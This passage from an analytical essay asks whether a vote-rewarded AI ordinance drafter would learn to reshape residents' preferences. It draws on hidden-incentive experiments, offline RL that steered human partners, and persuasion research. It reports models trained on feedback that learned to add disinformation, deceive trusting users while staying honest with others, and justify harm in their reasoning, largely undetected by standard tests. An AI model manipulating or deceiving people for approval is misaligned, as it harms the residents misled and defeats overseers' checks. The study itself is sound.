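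Kunievsky proved that a single elite in this model either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, whether there are two periods or infinitely many. Once opinion is evenly split, it stays there. Making persuasion cheaper never makes these moves smaller. In his numerical examples, greater patience and higher stakes also strengthen the pull toward an even split. But if nearly everyone agrees and persuasion is expensive, the elite may not find it worthwhile to divide them.

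The elite needs this insurance only because its own aims may change. If it were certain to want the closure again next year, it would leave support at 70 per cent and save its money.

The model also assumes that the elite knows exactly how much support it has. In a real vote, a policy with 50 per cent support in the polls is as likely to fail as to pass. If the polls are typically off by three points, an elite that wants to be 95 per cent sure of winning needs about 55 per cent support in the polls. To switch policies, it would then have to move opinion by ten points. That is still much easier than starting from 70 per cent, but an exactly even split would no longer be ideal for the elite.

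### Locking out a rival

The incentive to split the public evenly can reverse if two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, because the next elite can move a divided public as easily as the current one can.

Suppose 60 per cent of the public supports the closure. The elite in power, A, wants it this year and has a 90 per cent chance of wanting it next year, when its rival B will be in charge. If A leaves opinion alone, B can pay 0.25 to lower support to 50 per cent and reopen the streets. If A pays 0.25 to raise support to 70 per cent, undoing the closure would cost B as much as B would gain from it. A has then spent 0.25 for a 90 per cent chance of a benefit worth 1. Kunievsky calls positions like this "semi-locks" because they keep a policy in place without guaranteeing that A will still want it.

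When persuasion is cheaper, A needs a more united public to lock in the closure. If it costs a quarter as much, A has to raise support to 90 per cent to keep B from overturning the closure. But if the 25 in the cost formula falls below 4, even unanimous support isn't enough, because B could bring it down to 50 per cent for less than 1. In Kunievsky's calculations over a long horizon, rivals often keep opinion united when persuasion is expensive and move it toward an even split when it is very cheap.

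The drafter in the parking example has no rival, so the single-elite model fits it better, although the main thing the drafter gives up to persuade the public is votes on the current ordinance.

### Consensus or an even split

The drafter's reward determines which of these publics suits it best. Suppose that in the city where 70 per cent support the closure, persuasion again carries a penalty of 25x², in the same units as the reward.

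A drafter with a vote-share reward has no preference between closing the streets and keeping them open, so it proposes whichever is more popular. If it raises support for the closure by x and the change lasts for two rounds, it gains

2x − 25x²

which is highest when x is 0.04. It therefore moves support up to 74 per cent. If the change lasts for ten rounds, the first term becomes 10x, and the best single shift is 0.2, which takes support to 90 per cent. This drafter moves opinion toward *consensus*, the opposite direction from Kunievsky's elite.

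A drafter with a policy goal behaves like the elite if that goal may change. For example, the city might reward the drafter for reducing traffic this year and for bringing more shoppers into the centre next year. If the drafter is likely to need residents to change their minds, it has a reason to keep them divided.

| Reward | Support for the closure, starting from 70% |
|---|---|
| Pass count | 70% |
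| Vote share over two rounds | 74% |
| Vote share over ten rounds | 90% |
| Policy goal: always the closure | 70% |
| Policy goal: the closure now, with an even chance of the opposite next round | 63% |

The pass-count drafter has no reason to move opinion here, because the closure already passes easily. These results apply to a choice between two policies. A drafter with a fixed goal does gain from moving opinion when it can choose any policy along a line, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

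A little evidence suggests that rewarding broad support brings people together. The Habermas Machine comes closest to a vote-share drafter, because it is designed to find statements that a whole group will endorse. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to its success. When they repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British public, different groups moved in the same direction on some topics. After members criticized the first statement, the revised statements tended to give minority opinions more than proportional weight. A vote-share drafter could have an incentive to do the same, because minority votes also count toward its reward.

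Unlike the Habermas Machine, a drafter rewarded for later votes would gain from any consensus that made its ordinances popular, even one that was bad for the city. If it were easier to convince everyone that traffic was hopeless than to unite them behind a plan, the drafter could spread that belief and then win large majorities for modest ordinances.

### Where the comparison with recommenders fails

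A recommender can learn from far more attempts than a drafter can. Carroll and colleagues used records of 10,000 simulated users who made ten choices each, or 100,000 choices in total. A city that votes once a month would take more than 8,000 years to hold that many votes. Each vote produces thousands of ballots, but they are all reactions to the same ordinance, and usually to the same explanation. So the drafter would learn very slowly which kinds of influence work if it learned from real votes alone. It could practise on simulated residents, but what it learned would then depend on its designers' assumptions about how residents behave.

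Residents also see much less of the drafter than users see of a news feed. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates social networks whose members are language models. Recommendations raised the study's measure of polarization by 0.05 to 0.12 over a network where members saw only their neighbours' posts. The difference shrank when members of both networks saw the same number of posts, so part of the effect seems to have come from seeing more posts. One page of explanation a month may leave residents plenty of time to drift back to their original opinions. People do this in the model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) when they gradually use a recommender less.

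The drafter also has to propose one policy for everyone, while a recommender can give each user something different. We can see how much this matters with Kasirzadeh and Evans's five users by treating each click as a yes vote and comparing the average before and after the four partisans reach their maximum of 0.75.

| | Each user gets their favourite kind of post | Everyone gets a left-wing post |
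|---|---|---|
| Before polarization | 36% | 22% |
| After polarization | 68% | 38% |

Polarization adds 32 percentage points for the recommender but only 16 for the drafter, which still doesn't have a majority. All the extra support comes from people who were already on the left. To win, the drafter would need the centrist or someone on the right, and polarization hasn't made either more willing to vote yes. If polarization also made right-wing users more hostile to left-wing posts, which this simulation leaves out, the drafter would gain even less.

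Seeing the same material may also bring people together. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) simulates a system that can show different users different content. In the simulation, polarization can fall when the system also promotes posts that are popular with everyone.

But a drafter could get around part of this limit by writing a different explanation for each resident. They would all vote on the same parking charge, but a shopkeeper might read about customers and a parent about safer streets. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical model, suggests that this could leave residents less well informed. It describes an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off each person feels, so it tilts its advice toward what that person would like to believe. People who underestimate the tilt mistake it for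 information, and their political preferences then distort their beliefs about the facts. Even people who see through it learn less. A city could prevent this particular problem by requiring the drafter to give everyone the same explanation.

Finally, residents discuss ordinances with each other, and a drafter doesn't control that debate. In most of the recommender simulations, users change their minds only in response to what the system shows them. In a city, a shop owner can put a poster in the window, a newspaper can check the drafter's figures, and neighbours can compare what they have read.

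Discussion can change opinions a lot. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports results from vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, where participants discussed rules for AI. Their average rating of the statement that governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 before the discussion to 0.69 afterwards, while an index of how closely they agreed rose only from 0.41 to 0.43. Shifts like this might help a drafter move residents toward consensus or an even split at some times and undo its work at others.

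## Whether training would make the drafter act on the incentive

Even if residents believed every explanation and never compared what they had been told, a drafter that could gain by changing their opinions might not learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise the system's score. They call it *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

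Suppose the drafter could make ordinances easier to pass for years by writing explanations about traffic for three months. It would then have an incentive to write them. If training counts only the current month's vote, it doesn't credit the explanations with the later wins, so the incentive should stay hidden. Counting three years of votes would reveal the incentive, but the drafter may still not act on it because it has seen too few votes or has never tried such a campaign.

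A system can start acting on a hidden incentive when engineers change how they train it, even if they keep its reward the same. A city therefore learns little from a drafter's good behaviour in a trial unless it knows why the drafter behaved well.

### Two tests and a news simulation

In 2020 Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests to find out which training methods reveal this kind of incentive. In both, a learner can improve its later scores by giving up some of its present score, which the designers don't want it to do.

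In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero. The best guess for each is 0, but if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the first, the second will be exactly 0 on the next turn. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Always guessing 0 then gives an average squared error of 1 for each number, or 2 in total. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first number raises its error to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25.

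The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current turn, but cooperating adds a whole point to the next one. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should ignore the next turn and defect, and cooperating counts as failing the test. A drafter would "defect" by making the best case for this month's ordinance and "cooperate" by using the explanation to prepare residents for next month's.

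Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer process called population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner's own training still counted only the present turn. But when the population was large and the replacements were frequent, learners often failed. Learners that happened to cooperate were already benefiting from it by the time the outer process compared scores, so it copied them.

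Learners failed even when the outer process compared them on one turn at a time and so had no longer horizon. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the process was picking up a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the last turn too, so it tends to score well. One that switches to defecting gets the highest score once and then falls behind.

A similar correlation can mislead Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward for each action. A learner that mostly repeats its last move cooperates mainly after cooperating, when it earns 0, and defects mainly after defecting, when it earns −0.5. With no outer process and a discount factor of 0, the learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, it failed to learn to defect in ten. To get these failures, the researchers had to give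 the learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and make its previous move a cooperative one. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. So a discount factor of 0 usually hides the incentive, but not always.

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, and readers who like what they see visit more often. The recommender's task is to predict which articles readers will click. When an outer process selected among 20 recommenders, their predictions improved faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster.

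This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Among less accurate ones, the outer process was associated with less change than usual. If drafters are similar, a less accurate prototype could pass a safety trial that a more accurate version would fail. As in the other recommender simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how readers change.

### Moving learners around

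Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which puts several learners in copies of the same environment and moves each learner to a different copy as often as every turn. If a learner gives up reward to improve its copy, another learner gets the benefit.

For drafters, this could mean rotating 20 of them among 20 cities every month. A drafter that spent March reshaping the preferences of one city's residents would be in another city in April, and its replacement would benefit from the easier votes.

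Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was in small populations with very frequent comparisons, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With context swapping, Q-learning didn't fail in any run. But in the news simulation, the method made no significant difference to how fast or how far readers changed. The researchers think it doesn't suit that simulation because the copies drift apart, so the best recommendation in one may no longer be the best in another. Real cities differ from the start, so rotating drafters among them might work no better.

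### Training on a record of old votes

A city could try to hide the incentive by training its drafter only on a file of past ballots. How well this works depends on how the trainers use the file.

Developers could use the votes the city has collected to build a model that predicts how residents will vote, and then reward the drafter according to that model. The reward would always reflect residents' preferences at the time the city collected the votes, so changing their minds would not earn the drafter a better rating. Carroll and colleagues say that this two-step method can amount to judging everything by people's initial preferences, and warn that it can create an incentive to hold people to those preferences, including ones they would have outgrown.

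Alternatively, the trainers could apply reinforcement learning to the whole sequence of votes, so that the drafter learns which explanations came before easier ballots. The drafter may then learn the incentive from a fixed record. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI on records of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The AI then played with new people, under rules that doubled the reward if the human partner delivered the soup.

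The AI learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner and go fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion to pick up the plate and serve the soup. Nobody in the 25 recorded games had used this trick, but the records contained its parts. Some players had put plates down after picking them up by mistake, and some had picked up plates that were nearby.

A second experiment used 20 games for each kitchen in which only one player knew that tomato soup was worth more. The AI learned to block its partner's way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes. When the researchers paired the AI with a program that always fetched onions, it did about as well as AIs trained in other ways, so its advantage with people seems to have come from changing what they did.

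A drafter might combine parts of a voting record in the same way. One month's explanation may have made residents worry about road deaths, and worried residents may have approved a lower speed limit in another year. But the AI had 24,000 steps from 20 games to learn from, and a city's voting record would be far shorter.

### Training on simulated voters

The obvious way around the shortage is to simulate the public, as Koster and colleagues did in the investment game. They called their method "Democratic AI". Their simulated players had memory and changed how much they contributed as they experienced a redistribution scheme. But they all voted by a fixed formula. For each scheme, the researchers added up a player's payouts over ten rounds, measured as multiples of the coins the player received each round. If the totals were a and b, the player voted for the first scheme with probability

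1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

For example, the player had about an 80 per cent chance of voting for the first scheme if it paid one round's worth of coins more in total than the second.

The AI could not change this formula. It could make players contribute more, but not make them care less about money or more about equality. Training therefore gave it no incentive to change voters' preferences, so we can't infer from its good behaviour that a drafter would leave real voters' preferences alone. The AI also had no memory of earlier rounds.

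*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later planner that did have memory. It was trained to share out a common pool among four players over 40 rounds. Players chose how much of their share to return to the pool, where it grew by 40 per cent, and kept the rest. The planner's reward was the total that players kept over the game, so a high reward depended on players continuing to return money.

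The AI planner, trained on imitations of people, learned to cut off players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then bring them back with a generous offer. When the researchers tried this on real people, groups kept about 150 per cent more than under the best of three simple schemes. The planner had learned to give something now to get a response later, though it may have changed only people's behaviour and not what they wanted. People also preferred a simpler scheme modelled on the planner's, which they found fairer and easier to understand, so a planner rewarded for votes might have learned something else.

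More recent planners also deal with people who adapt. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) describes a planner that infers hidden traits of simulated agents as they respond to its rules, and is rewarded for their total welfare. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), the planner has to influence long-term cooperation indirectly, by allocating resources. Training can become unstable if the planner and the people change at similar speeds. Tacchetti and colleagues describe one solution, in which simulated people adapt quickly to each set of rules while the planner learns slowly from many batches of them. A planner trained this way learns from how people change under its rules. If a drafter's designers let opinions change as well as behaviour, the drafter could learn through this method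 that it gains by shaping those opinions.

### Language models that campaign for votes

The simulated players in these games respond to payments, but a drafter also writes explanations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write campaign statements for real congressional candidates. A larger model played 20 voters with different personalities, who each chose between two statements about the same candidate. One training method reinforced the statement that most voters preferred. The other also trained the writing model to predict the voters' comments.

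| Model and training | Votes won against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation, before and after | Statements with populist rhetoric, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, votes only | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, votes and comments | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, votes only | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, votes and comments | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

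Disinformation increased in all four cases, even though the models were told to be truthful. The simulated voters chose once and their personalities never changed, so the models could not have gained by preparing them for a later vote. A drafter with a horizon of one round could learn to mislead residents in the same way. If its false explanation wins the vote in March, residents may still believe it in April. The drafter would then have shaped their beliefs without any incentive to affect the April vote.

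El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. They did not test the campaign statements on real voters.

### Language models trained on users' feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes an experiment closer to preference shaping, in which researchers trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved acceptably almost everywhere, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of retraining.

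In one scenario, a user asks for advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user tries it, the simulation makes the experience pleasant, which can raise the user's later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead and give better feedback afterwards. A drafter might also change what people do to get better feedback. The researchers acknowledge that this scenario is unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only two steps.

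They also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. This is some evidence that long plans are hard to learn, but the researchers attribute the result to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The result is therefore weak reassurance for a city that would use its drafter for years.

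In another scenario, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. It learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Such targeting would matter less if the drafter wrote one explanation for everybody, because 2 per cent of residents can change the result only in a close vote. If it wrote a separate explanation for each resident, it could mislead the most trusting ones and be honest with anyone likely to check.

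Such behaviour may be hard to notice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers asked a model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. A drafter's written reasoning could similarly express concern for residents while its explanations misled them.

### Learning from a few dozen votes

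One objection is that live votes are too scarce for a drafter to discover that reshaping residents pays. Suppose support for its ordinances typically varies by 10 percentage points from one to the next, and a campaign would raise average support by 4 points. If the drafter compares n votes held after such campaigns with n other votes, the standard error of the difference is 10√(2/n). For the 4 points to be twice as large as this error,

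n = 8 × 10² / 4² = 50

That makes 100 votes, which would take more than eight years at one a month. Even that estimate assumes that residents return to their old opinions between campaigns, and that nothing else, such as the price of petrol, changes their votes.

The objection is strong against a drafter that learns from scratch by trial and error in one city. A vendor that pooled results from 100 cities would have 100 votes every month, although each campaign would still take just as long.

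A capable language model has presumably also read about advertising, election campaigns and governments that prepared the public for unpopular reforms. If a city told such a model to win as many votes as possible over three years, the model could plan a campaign before the first ballot. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" when a learner would pick up the behaviour through training. But a model that can plan doesn't need training on the city's votes to predict that a campaign would work.

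But a model can know how to run such a campaign without being inclined to run one. The model trained on thumbs-up ratings could presumably have misled users before that training, but it rarely did until training rewarded it. The researchers had about 128,000 different opening situations to train with, so their results don't show that a few dozen votes would change a model's behaviour.

However, the inclination could come from earlier training. In that study, harmful behaviour learned in one scenario consistently spread to related ones and often to quite different ones. If a city built its drafter from a chat model that had already learned to win approval by misleading people, the lack of local data would offer little protection. It would also offer little protection if the city itself asked for a three-year plan.

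### Keeping the most popular version

A vendor could also reveal the incentive by accident, through what amounts to population-based training. Suppose it supplies 20 cities with slightly different drafters and trains each one to win only the current month's vote. Every December, it replaces the four drafters that have the lowest approval with copies of the four that have the highest.

One of the drafters may happen to write explanations that make residents trust the council more in general. This drafter loses a few votes in January and February as a result, but gains more over the rest of the year. In December, the vendor copies that drafter to another city without knowing why it did well.

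With only twenty drafters and one comparison a year, selection would be slow, and Krueger and colleagues found that the outer process caused failures in the prisoner's dilemma only when populations were large enough and the intervals between comparisons short enough. Luck would also decide many of the comparisons, because each drafter has only 12 votes and some cities are easier to please. But the vendor could first test thousands of versions on simulated residents, running each for many simulated years. If those residents' opinions can change, this would be much closer to the conditions in which learners failed. An inspector who checked the winning drafter's training reward would find only the current month's vote.

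## How far a public's preferences can be moved

Training can teach an AI drafter to gain from changing residents' minds only if their minds can be changed and stay changed until the next vote. Nobody has tested this with an AI that drafts policy. The available evidence is about governments that changed how people lived, parties that changed their positions, chatbots that argued with paid volunteers, and social media feeds. In each case, both the size of the shift in opinion and how much of it lasted matter.

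### Living under a policy

Over thirteen years in government, the British Conservatives seem to have changed few minds by selling people council houses and shares in privatized companies. Stubager tested whether these sales affected the electorate's attitudes to economic policy, using structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked causes and effects together. He found little support for preference shaping and concluded that the theory would have to be respecified to be worth keeping.

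Owning a home may change which party people vote for without changing what they think about policy. *Support for Conservative Party rises with UK house prices, new research reveals* (Vowles, 2019) describes work by the economist Marta Schoch on the period from 1995 to 2007, when inequality in housing wealth grew sharply. This made homeowners more likely to support the Conservatives, but no more opposed to state ownership of public services. A party would benefit from that result, but an AI that drafts policy has no party for residents to support, so it gains only if they change their minds about the policies on the ballot.

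Opinions that follow from people's circumstances can change back. The political scientist Yotam Margalit concluded in a 2019 review that economic shocks alter people's policy preferences, but that the effect fades as the economy returns to normal.

Stockholm's congestion charge is the best-known case of support rising after a trial. Just before the trial began, around a third of residents supported the charge. From January to July 2006, drivers paid to cross a ring around the inner city, and traffic across it fell by about a fifth. In a referendum that September, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and within about five years support was roughly 70 per cent. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who studied the scheme, has said that many supporters were sure they had always liked it.

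A drafter could not simply copy what Stockholm did, because the city's politicians started the trial without a referendum, and a public vote would probably have stopped it. The drafter would first need a majority, which might be easier to get for a six-month trial than for a permanent charge. We also don't know how opinion would have changed without the charge, or how much of the new support came from people learning that it worked. But opinion moved by more than 30 points and stayed there while the charge remained in force, which no experiment using words alone has matched.

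### Following a party's lead

People can also change their minds about a policy because of who backs it. Finland provided a good test in December 2020, when a centre-left government decided to phase out the "retirement tube", which let older workers who lost their jobs draw earnings-related unemployment benefits until they retired. Most of the government's voters wanted to keep it. The same week, parliament approved raising the age of compulsory schooling from 16 to 18, which those voters liked better than the phase-out.

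For *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025) surveyed 2,106 people in September 2020 and 1,701 of them again the following February. Support for ending the retirement tube rose by 17 to 22 percentage points among voters of every governing party except the Left Alliance, where it rose by six. The researchers also measured how far individuals moved on a four-point scale of agreement.

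| Reform | Rise in support, government voters | Rise in support, opposition voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the retirement tube | 13.3% | 4.3% |
| Longer compulsory schooling | 8.7% | No clear change |

Earlier research found that support for the welfare state stays high and stable even when governments change it. In Finland, however, left-wing and right-wing supporters of the government shifted their views by about the same amount. Employed people aged 55 to 63, who had the most to lose from the end of the retirement tube, shifted theirs about as much as everyone else.

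Some of this may have been people accepting a decision they could no longer stop, rather than loyalty. The September questionnaire described both reforms as proposals, while the February one described them as approved by parliament. With only two surveys, Nemčok and colleagues couldn't check whether the two groups' opinions were already drifting apart, and the study doesn't show how people felt a year later.

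An AI drafter starts with no loyal supporters. But if residents liked its ordinances for a year, they might begin to trust its recommendations the way some Finns trusted their party's. The drafter could earn trust by accommodating residents' preferences, then use that trust to pass something they would otherwise have rejected.

### Arguing with a chatbot

A drafter's main tool is its explanations, for which the evidence is much better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The leading models moved these ratings by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group.

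The page attached to a parking ordinance is more like the 200-word messages that some participants read instead of having a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more than reading its message did, so the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. Telling the models about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. A drafter might therefore gain little by writing a separate explanation for each resident, at least on ordinary political questions.

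A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o was still there.

People's views on candidates seem harder to change than their views on policies. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, summarize experiments in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Massachusetts, similar conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs moved opinion by at least 10 points. The ballot measure is closer to the case of an AI drafting policy, since voters had to accept or reject a specific policy. Most people probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump, and few residents will have strong opinions about kerbside pricing.

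*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

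In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation.

| Effect | Share left | Time since the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on policy opinions | 36–42% | 1 month |
| Chatbots on support for a candidate | About a third | 1 month |
| Newer AI models on policy opinions | 14% (12.9 points fell to 1.9) | 5–10 months |
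| Human persuaders on policy opinions | 5% (7.3 points fell to 0.4) | 5–10 months |

The remaining 0.4-point effect from human persuaders could easily be due to chance. The remaining 1.9-point effect from AI probably isn't, although the true figure could be as low as 0.4.

Smaller studies have found mixed results on how long such changes last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgement were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a single chatbot conversation to reduce hostility between parties, but most of the effects had weakened by the next survey. That paper suggests that lasting change may take repeated conversations.

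The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters mainly because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up. A drafter with one page has room for fewer claims than a chatbot with a quarter of an hour, but residents may not notice which of the drafter's claims are false.

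Paid participants also read what researchers give them. The median length of these conversations was 14 minutes, and few residents will spend that long discussing a parking charge with the system that drafted it.

### Changing a mind and getting a vote

A resident who agrees with an ordinance may still do nothing to support it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to act, such as by signing a real petition with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

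In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue changed their opinions more than any other strategy but got the fewest signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of strategies. Most of the change in opinion came from people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did.

A drafter could therefore raise its share of the vote through a covariate shift, by getting supporters to turn out. The effect may not last, however. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also had AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised much more, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. If turnout works the same way, the drafter would have to mobilize its supporters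 again for each vote.

### Writing assistants and feeds

Residents know that an explanation is meant to persuade them, but they may be less alert to persuasion from an AI that helps them write to the council. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences and was deliberately biased toward one side.

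People who saw the AI's suggestions moved almost half a point closer to its position on a scale from 1 to 5, about an eighth of the range. This is similar to the effect of a conversation with a strong model. Even people who rejected every suggestion moved closer. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer that AI can make mistakes didn't prevent the shift. The report gives no later measurement, so we don't know how long the effect lasted. If a city let its AI drafter help residents write comments on an ordinance, it would also expose them to this kind of influence.

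The best evidence on the effects of long exposure comes from social media feeds, and those effects are usually small. Several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election changed what users saw, for example by replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. They found no effect on political attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain why earlier experiments found that turning off a feed's algorithm did not change political attitudes. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off did not change political attitudes in this experiment either, but turning it on for people who had used the chronological feed made their opinions on current issues more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations.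 For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and its effect lasted after it was switched off because they kept getting information from those activists. In the same way, a drafter that persuaded residents to subscribe to a sympathetic newsletter might influence them for longer than it could with a single explanation. A city therefore couldn't measure a drafter's influence by switching the drafter off for two months and checking whether opinion returned to what it had been.

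Neither change of feed affected which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the study suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than seven weeks to change. That would suit an AI drafter, which needs votes on current issues.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to move people in a direction most would approve of. Over six months around the 2024 US election, the researchers altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people. They tested five ranking methods, which included promoting posts that both parties would value and adding reliable news. On average, the methods reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support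 for partisan violence. These effects are small for half a year of daily exposure, although the researchers could alter feeds only on computers, not on phones.

### What pulls opinion back

Public opinion often moves against the direction of policy. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared US government spending with surveys on whether it was too high, too low or about right. When spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further, much as a thermostat turns down the heating once a room is warm.

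The thermostat pattern doesn't require anyone's ideal policy to change. In the agenda-setter model, a median voter who wants a 50-cent parking charge will support an increase when parking is free and oppose one when it costs a dollar. If residents' ideals always matched the policy in force, they would never think the government had gone too far. The pattern is therefore evidence that enacting a policy usually doesn't move people's ideals all the way to it. Stockholm's residents came to like the charge they had, but that doesn't mean they wanted a higher one.

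Opposing messages can also undo a drafter's persuasion. Vargiu and Nai point out that participants in the chatbot experiments heard one side in a controlled setting, while real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. If opponents of the parking charge have a chatbot as good as the drafter's, the effects of the two may largely cancel out. In a small city, though, there may be nobody willing to campaign against each month's ordinance.

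Distrust of a model only partly protects people from being persuaded by it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, for example about rent control or trade deficits. Some were first warned that the model was biased against their party, and the strongest warning made the conversation 28 per cent less persuasive. Even after this warning, 22.1 per cent of those who had firmly believed the misconception completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4 per cent without it.

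People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, but it kept most of its persuasive effect. They were also less willing to have such a conversation again, which might matter more over many rounds than the 28 per cent reduction in persuasion. A resident who knows that the drafter earns a point for every yes vote has a reason to distrust it too, but a different one from believing that it favours the other party. Merely learning that an AI wrote the explanation may make no difference, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research did not find messages labelled as AI-written less persuasive.

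Finally, the public changes as people die, come of age or move. Suppose newcomers who have never read the drafter's explanations replace a tenth of a city's voters each year. The effect of those explanations would then shrink by a little under 1 per cent a month, which is slow compared with forgetting. Once a policy is enacted, turnover may even help the drafter. Someone who moves to the city after the parking charge begins has never parked there for free, so they expect the charge.

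### Which kinds of influence could pay

In the earlier example, the drafter lost 0.6 points during a three-round campaign that then raised its chance of passing each ordinance by 0.3. If that gain faded by more than half each round, the drafter would never recover the lost points.

Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. In one study, about 60 per cent of the effect of an AI conversation disappeared within a month. In the longest follow-up, about 14 per cent remained after ten months, when almost nothing would have been left if the effect had kept fading at 60 per cent a month. A loss of 60 per cent in the first month and 10 per cent in each later month fits the figures from both studies fairly well, although they tested different models and people. In a city that votes monthly, the campaign would fail the test if its gain kept fading at the first month's rate, but these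 figures suggest that the fading would slow.

| Votes since the campaign | Total gain if 60% fades every month | Total gain if 60% fades at first, then 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
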